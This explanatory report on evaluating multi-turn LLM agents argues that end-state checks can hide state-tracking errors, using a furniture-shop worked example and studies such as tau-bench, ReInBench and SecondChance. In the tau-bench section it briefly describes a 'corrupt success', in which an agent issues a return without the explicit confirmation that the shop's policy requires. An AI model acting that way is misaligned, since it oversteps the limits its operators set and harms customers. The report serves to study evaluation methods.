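# Why endpoint task success can hide inconsistent state tracking in multi-turn LLM agents

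## What an agent has to keep track of, and how that is tested

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model carry out a task by reading a request, choosing a next step, and acting through software tools such as a database query or a booking form. Over a long conversation, the agent has to keep track of what the user wants, which record each request refers to, and where each fact came from. Researchers call this state tracking. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) defines it as maintaining and updating an internal representation of a system's condition as new inputs arrive. An agent can get the state wrong halfway through and still finish with the right result, and many agent benchmarks score only the result.

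### One task, three turns

For example, a furniture shop customer has two orders on their way to her home at 12 Mill Lane, a lamp (order A) and a desk (order B). She asks the shop's agent to send the lamp to her office at 40 Dock Street instead. The agent looks up her orders with a tool call, which is a structured command that other software executes, and the result lists both. The agent then changes the address on order A with another tool call and writes back to confirm. Her message, the tool calls and the reply together make one turn. In her second message, she says the office is shut that week and gives her sister's address, 9 Quay Road. In her third, she asks whether the desk is still coming on Friday. A run is an agent's complete attempt at one task, starting with the first user message, so this run has three turns.

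"State" has three meanings here. The environment state is what the databases, files and accounts that the agent acts on contain, in this case the shop's order records. The tracked state is what the agent takes to be true of the task at a given turn, as its notes, answers or actions show. The reference state is the correct state after each turn, which an evaluator works out from the conversation and the tool results. The agent has made a tracking error when its tracked state differs from the reference state. The environment state, however, can differ from both without any mistake. If the agent answers the second message by asking the customer to confirm the change, the turn ends with Quay Road as the address she wants and Dock Street still in the database.

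*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li et al., 2026), a survey, represents a tool call as Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*): executing tool *d* with arguments *u* in environment state *s* returns feedback *f* and leaves a new environment state *s′*. The model then chooses its next action from the interaction history and its own memory, such as a scratchpad summary. It does not receive the environment state itself, so it relies on its own notes and on tool feedback, some of which may be many turns old.

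State is made up of slots, each of which holds a value. For example, the delivery address of order A is a slot, and "9 Quay Road" is its value. Each slot belongs to an entity, such as an order or a person. The source of a value may be a customer's message, a tool result, a policy document or the agent's own earlier notes.

An overwrite error is an update that changes the wrong slot, erases a value that is still needed, or leaves the old value in use. For example, the agent keeps arranging delivery to Dock Street after the customer has changed the address to Quay Road. A binding error attaches a reference, value or action to the wrong entity, as when the customer asks about the desk and the agent gives her the lamp's delivery date. A provenance error is reliance on a source that is wrong, outdated or not authoritative, even if the value happens to be right. An agent makes this error if it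 replies "yes, Friday" because the customer's question mentioned Friday, without checking the carrier's schedule, even if the desk does arrive on Friday. These categories can overlap. If the agent wrongly takes "send it to my sister" to mean the desk and writes Quay Road onto order B, a binding error has caused an overwrite error.

A run has endpoint success if it passes a check of its final answer, its final environment state, or both, regardless of the steps the agent took. Evaluators often use an end-state check, which compares the final environment state with the expected one. A masked error is a state-tracking error in a run that still has endpoint success. To find masked errors, evaluators need a process measure, which is a score computed from the run's steps and not only its ending.

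### Inferring the tracked state

An evaluator can read the shop's database directly, but has to infer the agent's tracked state from its notes, answers and tool calls. If the agent keeps notes, they show what it wrote down, but its next action may draw on something else in the conversation. Each answer or tool call reveals only a slot or two. For example, the call that changes order A's address reveals an order number and an address, but nothing about the desk. *MultiWOZ-DF* (2022) describes the same kind of inference in an older collection of dialogues between people, where the database query that the human agent ran at each turn serves as a proxy for what that person believed the user wanted.

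Evaluators can also pause a task to ask the model about the current state. Rezaee and colleagues tested this kind of probe in small artificial worlds. In one, three figures stand on a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model has to say whether one figure is now to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap, 54% after one swap and 48% after two, which is close to chance. GPT-4o stayed at 90% or above throughout. Both models were superseded long ago, but the result from a control is still relevant. The control ignored every swap and answered from the starting order, yet it was right between 39% and 61% of the time after one to ten swaps. Because there are only two possible answers, a correct reply to one probe is weak evidence that the model has the correct state. A probe can also change what it measures, since the question may prompt the model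 to reread the transcript and work out a value that it was not using before.

### Scoring every turn

Grading the state turn by turn began before LLM agents, in research on task-oriented dialogue systems, programs that book a restaurant or a train through conversation. One component of such a system tracked the dialogue state. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) defines this task as correctly inferring the state of the conversation, such as the user's goal, from all the dialogue up to the current turn.

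*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), the earlier of two datasets that shaped the field, contains about 10,000 written conversations labelled with the state of the dialogue. In each conversation, one person played the user and another the agent. According to *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020), a corrected edition, the crowd worker playing the agent recorded the updated state after every user message, saw the database entries that matched it, and used them to write a reply. The original reference state was therefore one person's tracked state, entered during the conversation, and *MultiWOZ 2.2* describes this procedure as prone to noisy annotations.

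The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset followed, with 20,000 dialogues over 45 services in 20 domains. According to *SGD-QA* (2021), the label on each turn gives the active intent, the slots the user has asked about, and the slot values assigned so far, and 78% of the test data involves services that were not in the training data. To help it handle unseen services, the model receives plain-language descriptions of each service's slots. Today's agents use descriptions of their tools in much the same way. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects the dataset with the protocol that many current agents use to reach their tools.

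The standard score for this work is joint goal accuracy: the share of turns at which every slot is right. Over *N* turns it is

JGA = (number of turns at which tracked state = reference state) / *N*.

Suppose the furniture agent has one address wrong at turn 2 and corrects it at turn 3. Its joint goal accuracy is 2/3. Without the correction it is 1/3, because an uncorrected mistake also counts against every later turn. A turn counts as correct only if every slot is right. TRADE, a tracker from 2019, got 96.92% of individual slots right on MultiWOZ but 48.62% of whole turns.

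Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report TRADE's figures in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, which examines whether component scores predict how well a whole system serves its user. They built four trackers into otherwise identical systems and had each system talk to a simulated user with a fixed set of 1,000 goals. A dialogue succeeded only if the system both offered something that met all the user's constraints and supplied all the requested information within 20 turns.

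| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy (%) | Dialogues that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MDBT | 15.57 | 18.8 |
| SUMBT | 46.65 | 27.8 |
| TRADE | 48.62 | 22.4 |
| COMER | 48.79 | 17.3 |

Among the three stronger trackers, the ranking by turn score is the reverse of the ranking by tasks completed. COMER had the best turn score of all but completed fewer tasks than MDBT, which had every slot right on fewer than one turn in six. Takanobu and colleagues suggest noisy annotations as a possible cause. They also point out that single-turn tests usually give the system a correct history, whereas in a live conversation its earlier errors carry over into later turns. In one of their sample dialogues, the system built on SUMBT missed the price range, and the conversation then got stuck, with the simulated user repeatedly asking for a postcode.

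These results are old and concern a different kind of system. The turn scores also came from recorded dialogues and the success rates from live ones, so they cannot be used to determine how often a single run had the wrong state partway through but the right result at the end. Measuring that requires both scores from the same run.

In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, an early test of LLMs, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) gave ChatGPT a few examples and evaluated it on MultiWOZ 2.2. It tracked the full state correctly at 27% of turns, yet 44% of dialogues counted as successful. The first figure is a share of turns and the second a share of dialogues, so the gap does not by itself show how many errors were masked. When ChatGPT was given the correct state at each turn, success rose to 68%. Tracking errors had therefore caused some of the failures, but about a third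 of dialogues failed even with the correct state. In a small trial with people, 19 of 25 conversations succeeded, with about one clarification or correction in each. Hudeček and Dušek concluded that single-turn evaluation, which penalises errors the user soon corrects, is too rigid.

### Scoring the ending

Dialogue researchers were already measuring outcomes before LLM agents, using the task-success rate. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes this as how well the system meets the information requirements set by the user's goals, for instance whether it found the right type of venue and returned everything the user asked for. Task success became the main measure for LLM agents, partly because of how they are built. An older dialogue system had a tracker that produced a list of slots and values at every turn, which could be compared with the labels. An LLM agent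 may keep no such list, but it leaves behind a changed database that an evaluator can inspect. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares that database with the one a correct run would leave.

Xu and colleagues describe a shift from judging whether a single tool call is correct to judging whether the whole system is reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, find that agent evaluation now centres on the average rate of task success. Some dialogue researchers are also sympathetic to this change. *PyTOD* (2025) still reports joint goal accuracy, but acknowledges that turn-based evaluations often fail to reflect whether a system can satisfy complex goals in real interactions. It also describes a problem that an end-state check cannot detect: if the system loses a previously correct slot when it re-estimates the state, the user may have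 to repeat information.

*ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) still uses turn-level labels, and applies them to models that use tools. It contains 11,111 generated dialogues of about nine turns each. The state consists of the name of the interface the system is preparing to call, its input parameters, and the values the user has supplied for them. The GPT-based models tested predicted this state poorly, and did worse as the dialogues grew longer.

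### Three meanings of "consistency"

Writers on agents use "consistent" for several properties, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that an agent behaves alike when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Their outcome consistency takes the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds eight times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Companion measures compare the mix of actions, their order, and the resources used between runs. None of these measures needs a reference state, so an agent that confuses the lamp with the desk and recovers in the same way every time gets the highest score.

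This report is about consistency from turn to turn within a run, meaning whether the tracked state matches the reference state after the first message, the change of address, and the question about Friday. Joint goal accuracy measures this for systems that write out their full state, but an evaluator can usually see only parts of an LLM agent's state.

"Consistency" can also mean agreement between what an agent observes, says and does. For example, a tool result may give Monday as the desk's delivery date while the agent tells the customer Friday, or the agent may promise her delivery to Quay Road but enter Dock Street in the database. Checking for such clashes is a practical way to look for tracking errors, because an evaluator can detect them from the transcript alone, often without working out a full reference state. A clash shows that something in the run went wrong, though the agent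 may have tracked the state correctly and only worded a message badly. Agreement is weaker evidence that the state is correct, because an agent can act consistently on a mistake. If it has mistaken order B for the lamp order, it can look up order B, tell the customer that it is changing order B, and then change order B. All these steps agree, but the wrong piece of furniture will go to Quay Road.

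## How a run can end correctly after the state went wrong

An endpoint check gives a whole run a single pass or fail, and benchmark designers often want it to ignore the steps the agent took. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business cases such as returns and insurance claims, compares the final database with an expected one and lets the agent reach it by any sequence of reads and writes. But runs with very different histories then get the same verdict, including runs in which the agent had the state wrong for several turns.

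### A worked example

Another customer of the furniture shop has two new orders, A and B, and neither has a delivery address. She gives the agent one instruction per turn, and the agent writes the addresses into the shop's database.

| Turn | Customer's instruction | Correct state (A / B) | Agent's state (A / B) | Slots right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send order A to Elm Street | Elm / empty | Elm / empty | 2 of 2 |
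| 2 | Send order B to Oak Road | Elm / Oak | Oak / empty | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | Send order B to Elm Street as well | Elm / Elm | Oak / Elm | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | Send both to Elm Street | Elm / Elm | Elm / Elm | 2 of 2 |

At turn 2 the agent attaches Oak Road to order A instead of order B. This binding error overwrites A's correct address and leaves B without one. At turn 3 the agent sets B correctly but leaves A at Oak Road. At turn 4 it does what the customer asks, and the database ends up correct. The run passes an end-state check, although the agent had every slot right at only 2 of 4 turns and got only 5 of 8 slot values right overall.

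The agent never noticed its mistake, but the customer happened to repeat herself, and her last message overwrote it. If she had stopped after turn 3, order A would still have Oak Road on it and the run would fail the same check. The agent's tracking over the first three turns is the same in both cases, so whether the run passes depends on the customer's script.

Now suppose the warehouse ships order A to Oak Road just after turn 2, so turn 4 comes too late to redirect the parcel. If the shop's software refuses to edit a shipped order, the wrong address stays in the database and the run fails the check. If the software accepts the edit, the database shows Elm Street for both orders and the run passes, but the parcel still arrives at Oak Road. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) rules out late repairs by design, because its environment has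 no operation that restores an earlier state. A wrong write should therefore be more likely to reach the final comparison. Even so, the paper describes task success as a single bit that doesn't show where a run broke.

An end-state check can pass many histories in which the state was wrong along the way. If the address on each of the two orders can be empty, Elm or Oak, there are nine possible states after each turn and 9⁴ = 6,561 possible histories over four turns. The check passes all 9³ = 729 histories that finish with Elm Street on both orders, but only one of them has the correct state after every turn. A competent agent will produce that history far more often than once in 729 passes, but we can't distinguish it from the other 728 by the verdict alone.

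Software testers have a measure for this kind of loss, called "squeeziness". *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes it as *H*(*I*) − *H*(*O*) for a function with input *I* and output *O*. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. If all 6,561 histories were equally likely, the input would have 12.7 bits of entropy and the pass-or-fail verdict would have 0.5, a loss of about 12.2 bits. Clark and Hierons, who devised the measure, found a strong correlation between squeeziness and how often a program hides a fault.

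### Five ways to mask an error

*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates faults, also uses the term "masking" for faults that leave a program's output within its specification. An agent's run can mask an error in at least five ways. Most of the real examples below come from *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* by González and Díaz (2026), who tested a website assistant that answers visitors' questions and collects four pieces of information from them. For home buyers, these are budget, location, requirements and contact details. The assistant's state is four yes-or-no flags, one for each item, and the paper shows the flags after every turn beside the correct ones.

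A mistake can produce the right value by coincidence. If the furniture agent looks up the lamp's delivery date when the customer asked about the desk, and both are due on Friday, its answer is correct. In one of González and Díaz's conversations, a visitor asks for "general office cleaning" and the assistant marks the type of building as known, although under the test's rules the visitor had not yet supplied it. Two turns later he confirms that it is an office, which makes the assistant's record correct.

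Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) give an example in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. A faulty line triples a number when it should add two. Given 5, it produces 15 instead of 7, but the next step takes the remainder after division by 4, which is 3 in both cases, so a test of the result passes. Given 4, it produces 12 instead of 6, the remainders are 0 and 2, and the test fails. They looked for cases where an error disappears like this among real faults in Java programs. The rate was 0% when they tested single methods and 11.4% when they ran a whole program, a compiler with 132 known faults. Earlier studies, which mostly used artificial faults, found rates from 7.4% to 78%. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps when testing whole systems. An endpoint check on an agent is also a whole-system test, and an error in the agent's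 state can disappear at many steps before the check.

An agent can even reach the correct final state by doing nothing. If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that has lost track of which ticket she means may also leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same weakness in 5 of 115 retail tasks. It also reports that when a successful run was replayed with one database write corrupted, the score dropped from 1 to 0, so the τ-bench check does work as intended when a wrong value remains at the end.

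The agent or the user may repair the state before the run ends. One home buyer gives her requirements and her budget in the same message, but the assistant records only the requirements. It adds the budget a turn later, while processing her answer about location. González and Díaz suggest that access to the full conversation history lets the assistant recover evidence it had missed.

A run can still end correctly if nothing reads the wrong value. Suppose that exactly one of *m* slots is wrong, that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the rest of the task and the final check together read *k* slots. They miss the wrong slot with probability 1 − *k*/*m*. With ten slots, of which three are read, that is 70%. If the customer returns with a second request that reads three other slots, the chance that both requests miss the error is 40%.

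Real errors are more likely in slots the agent is currently changing. The final check often covers those slots, which lowers the share of errors it misses. Coincidence and repair raise that share because they can hide an error even in a slot the task reads.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved agents' runs immediately after a real error and had various models continue from there. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own tests, but 40 of those left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. This shows that a benchmark with executable database tests can pass a run with the damage still there. Because every continuation began with an error, the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary runs.

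Most errors in the reasoning that models write before answering a question go unused. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps of such reasoning led to the final answer and found that 79.6% of errors did not connect to it, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% did connect to the answer, but the answer was still correct. A model can abandon a line of thought, but a wrong delivery address stays in the database until someone changes it.

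An agent with a wrong record can still act correctly if it rereads the source first. Its notes may list Oak Road for order A, but before confirming the delivery it looks up the order and uses the address in the database. The notes are still wrong, and a later turn may rely on them. Showing an agent the correct state also doesn't guarantee that it will use it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave agents a new work order for a step they had already finished, to test whether they would book it again. To judge whether the step was finished, the larger of the two models used its own earlier execution record rather than the task state it was shown, so an accurate checklist only partly prevented the repeat booking.

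**Cancellation.** Two errors can offset each other. A home-buying assistant uses four flags to track whether it knows a buyer's email address, requirements, budget and town. The buyer gives her email address, then asks for three bedrooms and a swimming pool. The assistant marks her budget as known and leaves her requirements unmarked. She names a town, which it records correctly, but it then asks for the requirements she has already given. She replies with her maximum budget, and it marks the requirements as known. All four flags are now correct, although two were wrong for two turns. The final flags would be the same whether the second update was another error or a late repair based on her earlier message. Either way, the assistant asked her a redundant question.

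### How many successes contain an error

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 runs, and a turn-by-turn review finds a tracking error in 20 of those 70. Its success rate is 70%, but its strict success rate, which counts only passes without a tracking error, is 50%. The masked share, or the fraction of passes that contain a tracking error, is 20/70, or 28.6%. Strict success is a simple gated score, which counts a correct ending only if the process also meets a requirement.

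Success rate and strict success rate can rank agents differently. If another agent passes 60 of 100 runs and has tracking errors in 5 of those passes, its success rate is ten points lower than the first agent's, but its strict success rate is higher, at 55%. The masked share leaves out failed runs. If 25 of the first agent's 30 failures also contain a tracking error, it made errors in 45 runs, and the endpoint check passed 20 of them, or 44%. This percentage measures how often the check misses runs with errors, whereas the masked share measures how far to trust a pass.

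González and Díaz score the assistant's turns and endings separately. State-transition accuracy, their name for joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns after which the recorded state matches the reference state. Terminal-state accuracy is the share of conversations whose final recorded state matches the final reference state. In the worked example, state-transition accuracy is 50% and terminal-state accuracy is 100%.

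Over 34 scripted conversations, the assistant had the exact state after 101 of 119 turns (84.9%) and at the end of 32 conversations (94.1%). As with ChatGPT's scores on MultiWOZ, the gap between these percentages does not give the masked share, the fraction of correct endings that follow an earlier error, which has to be counted from the individual conversations. In the published turn tables, 10 of the 32 correct endings (31%) follow at least one incorrect state. Strict success, which requires a correct state after every turn, is therefore 22 of 34 (65%), compared with an ordinary success rate of 94%.

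A company ran this small test on its own product, using conversations it wrote to be difficult, so the 31% does not estimate how often agents in general mask errors. The scoring could also err in either direction, because the count depends on how strict the rule is about when "office cleaning" reveals the type of building. The flags record only whether the visitor has given a location, not which one. When a visitor changes Almería to Málaga, the flag is correct even if the assistant keeps the old city, so this method cannot detect that overwrite error.

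### Repair and success

Repair is the best studied of the five. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset built from 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browse the web and operate desktop programs. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered if the agent later resolved it without outside help. Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%). Recovery typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no observable sign of having recognised the error.

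To compare successes with failures, Duan and colleagues computed the share of errors recovered in each run that contained any, and averaged these shares. The mean was 71.9% in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. They also grouped 727 such runs by how much the agent had recovered:

| Errors recovered in the run | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0 |
| Some | 18.0 |
| None | 20.6 |

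Many of the successful runs therefore included an error that the agent had repaired, which an endpoint check would not reveal. It is harder to establish whether the repairs caused the success, because easier tasks and stronger models make both recovery and completion more likely. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The low figure for partial recovery may have a similar explanation, since runs in that group had at least two errors and their tasks may have been harder.

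In ReInBench, about one run in five completed its task although the agent recovered from none of its errors, and in the average successful run 28% of errors remained. Unless the labels are wrong, something other than repair kept those errors from showing in the result. ReInBench also includes errors beyond state tracking, such as typing into the wrong field and switching between two pages without learning anything new. Its agents worked from a single instruction, not a conversation in which the user keeps changing the task.

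Dokme and colleagues found much less repair. Without help, the 12 models they tested corrected about 2% of errors, and the best, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21%. The difference from ReInBench is probably due to the kind of error. A click on the wrong field is soon visible in a screenshot, but Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed stored data, and software often reports such changes as successes. For example, an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line gets a message that the operation worked. Most of their models also had to continue from another model's history. The furniture agent's mistake at turn 2 is also a silent change to stored data, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an agent would correct it unprompted.

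### Should a repaired error count?

Researchers disagree on how to count errors that are later repaired, partly because they have different aims. *InT* (2026), a method for training models to reason, looks for the step that made a solution fail, so it reasonably excludes any error from which the model later recovers. State-transition accuracy counts an error at every turn until the repair. Dokme and colleagues take a position in between. For their customer-service tasks, a complete recovery requires the agent to correct the error, finish the task, follow the shop's or bank's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error, before or after fixing it.

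One argument against counting repaired errors is that a careful employee would also check their work and correct mistakes. A score that penalises every mistake could favour an agent that makes few visible notes over one that writes down its assumptions and revises them. Hudeček and Dušek raise a similar objection to single-turn scores, which they consider too rigid.

That argument is strongest when the agent corrects its notes before acting on them. It is weaker once the wrong value has reached the shop's database, because the warehouse could ship the order before the agent corrects it. Dokme and colleagues examined when errors became impossible to fix in 30 recorded runs from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. In nine runs, the erroneous action itself made the error impossible to fix, while in 14 the error could still be fixed at the end. An agent could therefore make the same kind of mistake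 in both groups, but only runs in the second could still end correctly.

In the worked example, the agent deserves no credit for recovery because the customer made the repair, without knowing there was anything to correct. Dokme and colleagues leave such cases out of their dataset because a later request has removed the error's effect and nothing remains to repair. That is reasonable in a test of recovery, but a test of state tracking should count these cases, because the next customer may not repeat herself and the error would then remain.

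A run with a repaired error can therefore still count as a success when an evaluator is checking whether this customer got what she asked for. But the error should count when predicting how the agent will perform with other customers, whose conversations may not include a chance to correct it. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting the number of runs with an error alongside the success rate, and by recording for each repair whether the agent or the user made it and what the agent had already done with the wrong value.

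## The case for grading the end state

Many designers of agent benchmarks grade only the end state, for good reasons, even though they know that an agent can lose track of the state along the way and still finish correctly. The furniture shop's customer wants her lamp delivered to the right address. She never sees the tool calls and doesn't benefit if the agent makes them in an approved order. The shop wants much the same thing, because its warehouse ships to whatever address is in the database.

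Tasks also tend to have many correct routes. An agent that needs four independent lookups can make them in 24 equally good orders, and it may also ask the customer an extra question or retry a failed call. If an evaluator picks one route as the reference and marks every departure from it as an error, good runs will fail. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) rejects reference routes for this reason. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) adds that a matching sequence of calls does not guarantee that the intended change took place.

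A simple program can also compare two databases. It returns the same result every time and nobody has to label the individual steps, so the result is useful for training as well as testing. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, training on pass-or-fail results raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, from 51.70% to 60.78%.

AI companies give similar advice to people who build agents. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide warns against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy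 of Harness Engineering* also recommends outcome-based checks over a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks. However, it suggests having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, so the grade still depends partly on the steps.

Anthropic also considers the process. Its sample test for a refund agent checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but also that the agent made a call to verify the customer's identity and that the conversation stayed within ten turns. Anthropic also doesn't accept a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. It objects to grading a whole route against a template, which still allows checks on a few steps that matter in themselves.

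### How τ-bench grades a run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) turned this view into a test that many later designers have copied or tried to improve. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each run starts from a fresh database, which in the retail tasks holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. It can read the database only through those tools.

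A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to find this rule, work out both amounts and let her choose.

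The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The shop's software enforces some of the policy, for example by returning an error if the agent uses a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, an airline passenger's free baggage depends on her membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

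When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output).

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct write actions would leave, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can make any lookups, in any order.

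A designer can grade the end state without anticipating every sequence of actions, but only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the simulated customer's instruction did not mention a payment method, she could choose a different one in each run, and an agent that served her correctly might fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity that the conversation revealed, and repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

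Some tasks have more than one acceptable end state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* leaves out workflows with several defensible resolutions, which makes its grading cleaner but its tasks less like ordinary office work. If a designer overlooks a good end state, an end-state check is unfair in much the same way as a check against a reference route. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but it failed the task. Anthropic also describes a grader in another benchmark that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After its researchers fixed that and other faults and used a less restrictive setup, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

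Yao and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error. A reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run, because an agent could issue a return without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. Such a run is a corrupt success, one that reaches the correct end state but breaks a requirement on the way. They accepted this because their rule is fast and objective and the tasks were already hard enough. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

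### What repeated runs reveal

An agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs may be fairly good at every task, or perfect at three tasks in four and hopeless at the rest. To tell these apart, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over tasks. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs on a task, the estimate for that task is

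pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*.

Suppose an agent passes three of its four runs on a task. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three contain only passes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Squaring the success rate would give 0.5625, but this tends to overestimate with so few runs. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. With only one failure in four, any pair contains a pass, so pass@2 is 1. Pass@k may matter to a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but the shop's owner should care about pass^k because a customer gets only one run.

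The share of runs a model passes can be far higher than the share of tasks it passes every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* tested each model 20 times per task. Before the extra training, Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.70% of its runs. It passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% all 20 times, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly 78% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its runs and 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

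Repetition is therefore a good way to find unstable errors, which an agent makes in some runs and which spoil the ending when they occur. It is much less use for masked errors. Suppose an agent makes a tracking error in a fraction *e* of its runs, something hides the error from the final check in a fraction *m* of those, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The agent then passes with probability

*p* = 1 − *e*(1 − *m*),

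and the expected value of pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. An agent that errs in 40% of runs and has half its errors hidden passes 80% of the time. So does an agent that errs in 20% of runs and has none hidden. Both have a pass^8 of about 17%, and no value of *k* will separate them, although the first errs twice as often. If something hides the error every time, pass^k stays at 1 however often the agent makes it.

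That last case is realistic, because repeating a τ-bench task changes the wording of the conversation but not the customer's instruction or the starting database. If the instruction tells the customer to finish by asking for both orders to go to Elm Street, that request will overwrite any earlier mistake in every run. To expose the mistake, the evaluator would have to change the task so that the customer stops one message earlier. Someone who holds the end-state view could accept this change, because the evaluator could still grade only the ending of the new task.

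### An end-state test without a database

Building a realistic database and the tools that act on it takes a lot of work. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, which took 14 months to develop, with about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps and another 40,000 for the benchmark. Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, replaces the software with language models and a written scenario. The scenario lists the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting contents of the customer's accounts, the expected final state and the behaviour expected of the agent.

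One model plays the customer and others play the tools. After each tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the run so far and writes out what the database would now contain, called the proxy state. A product search leaves the proxy state unchanged. A call to add $200 to a balance changes it only if the tool's reply reports success. The next tool reply must agree with the proxy state, so the tools behave as if they shared a database. The tracker rereads the whole run each time instead of updating its previous output, so an early mistake doesn't automatically carry over.

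At the end, a judge model compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It determines whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A second judge model checks for facts that the simulated customer or tools made up.

Chuang and colleagues tested agents on 51 scenarios, running each ten times. The judges agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. The simulated tools made up information in 1.33% of cases, and the simulated customer did in 0.67%. Both rates rose when the researchers removed facts from the scenarios, so the method depends on carefully written scenarios. Stronger models generally scored higher, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 85.76% of the goals.

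The method still lets agents take any route to the goal, as end-state grading intends, but the state itself is no longer certain. By default, the same GPT model plays the customer, the tools, the tracker and the judges, so it could misread a tool reply while tracking the state and then miss that mistake while judging. Even with agreement above 90%, a fair number of verdicts could be wrong. The method may be good enough for comparing clearly different agents, but it is a weak basis for ranking two agents a few points apart.

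The state tracker follows the imagined database, which is the environment state, rather than what the agent takes to be true. The method produces a written state after every tool call, and an evaluator could compare each one with a reference state, but Chuang and colleagues use the method for a verdict on the whole run. In their results, an untrained Qwen3 model completed 74.75% of goals in conversations of one or two turns and 42.75% in those of five or more. More detailed grading could help explain this gap, because the verdicts don't show whether the model lost track of the longer conversations or whether those tasks were harder to begin with.

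### Stricter checks

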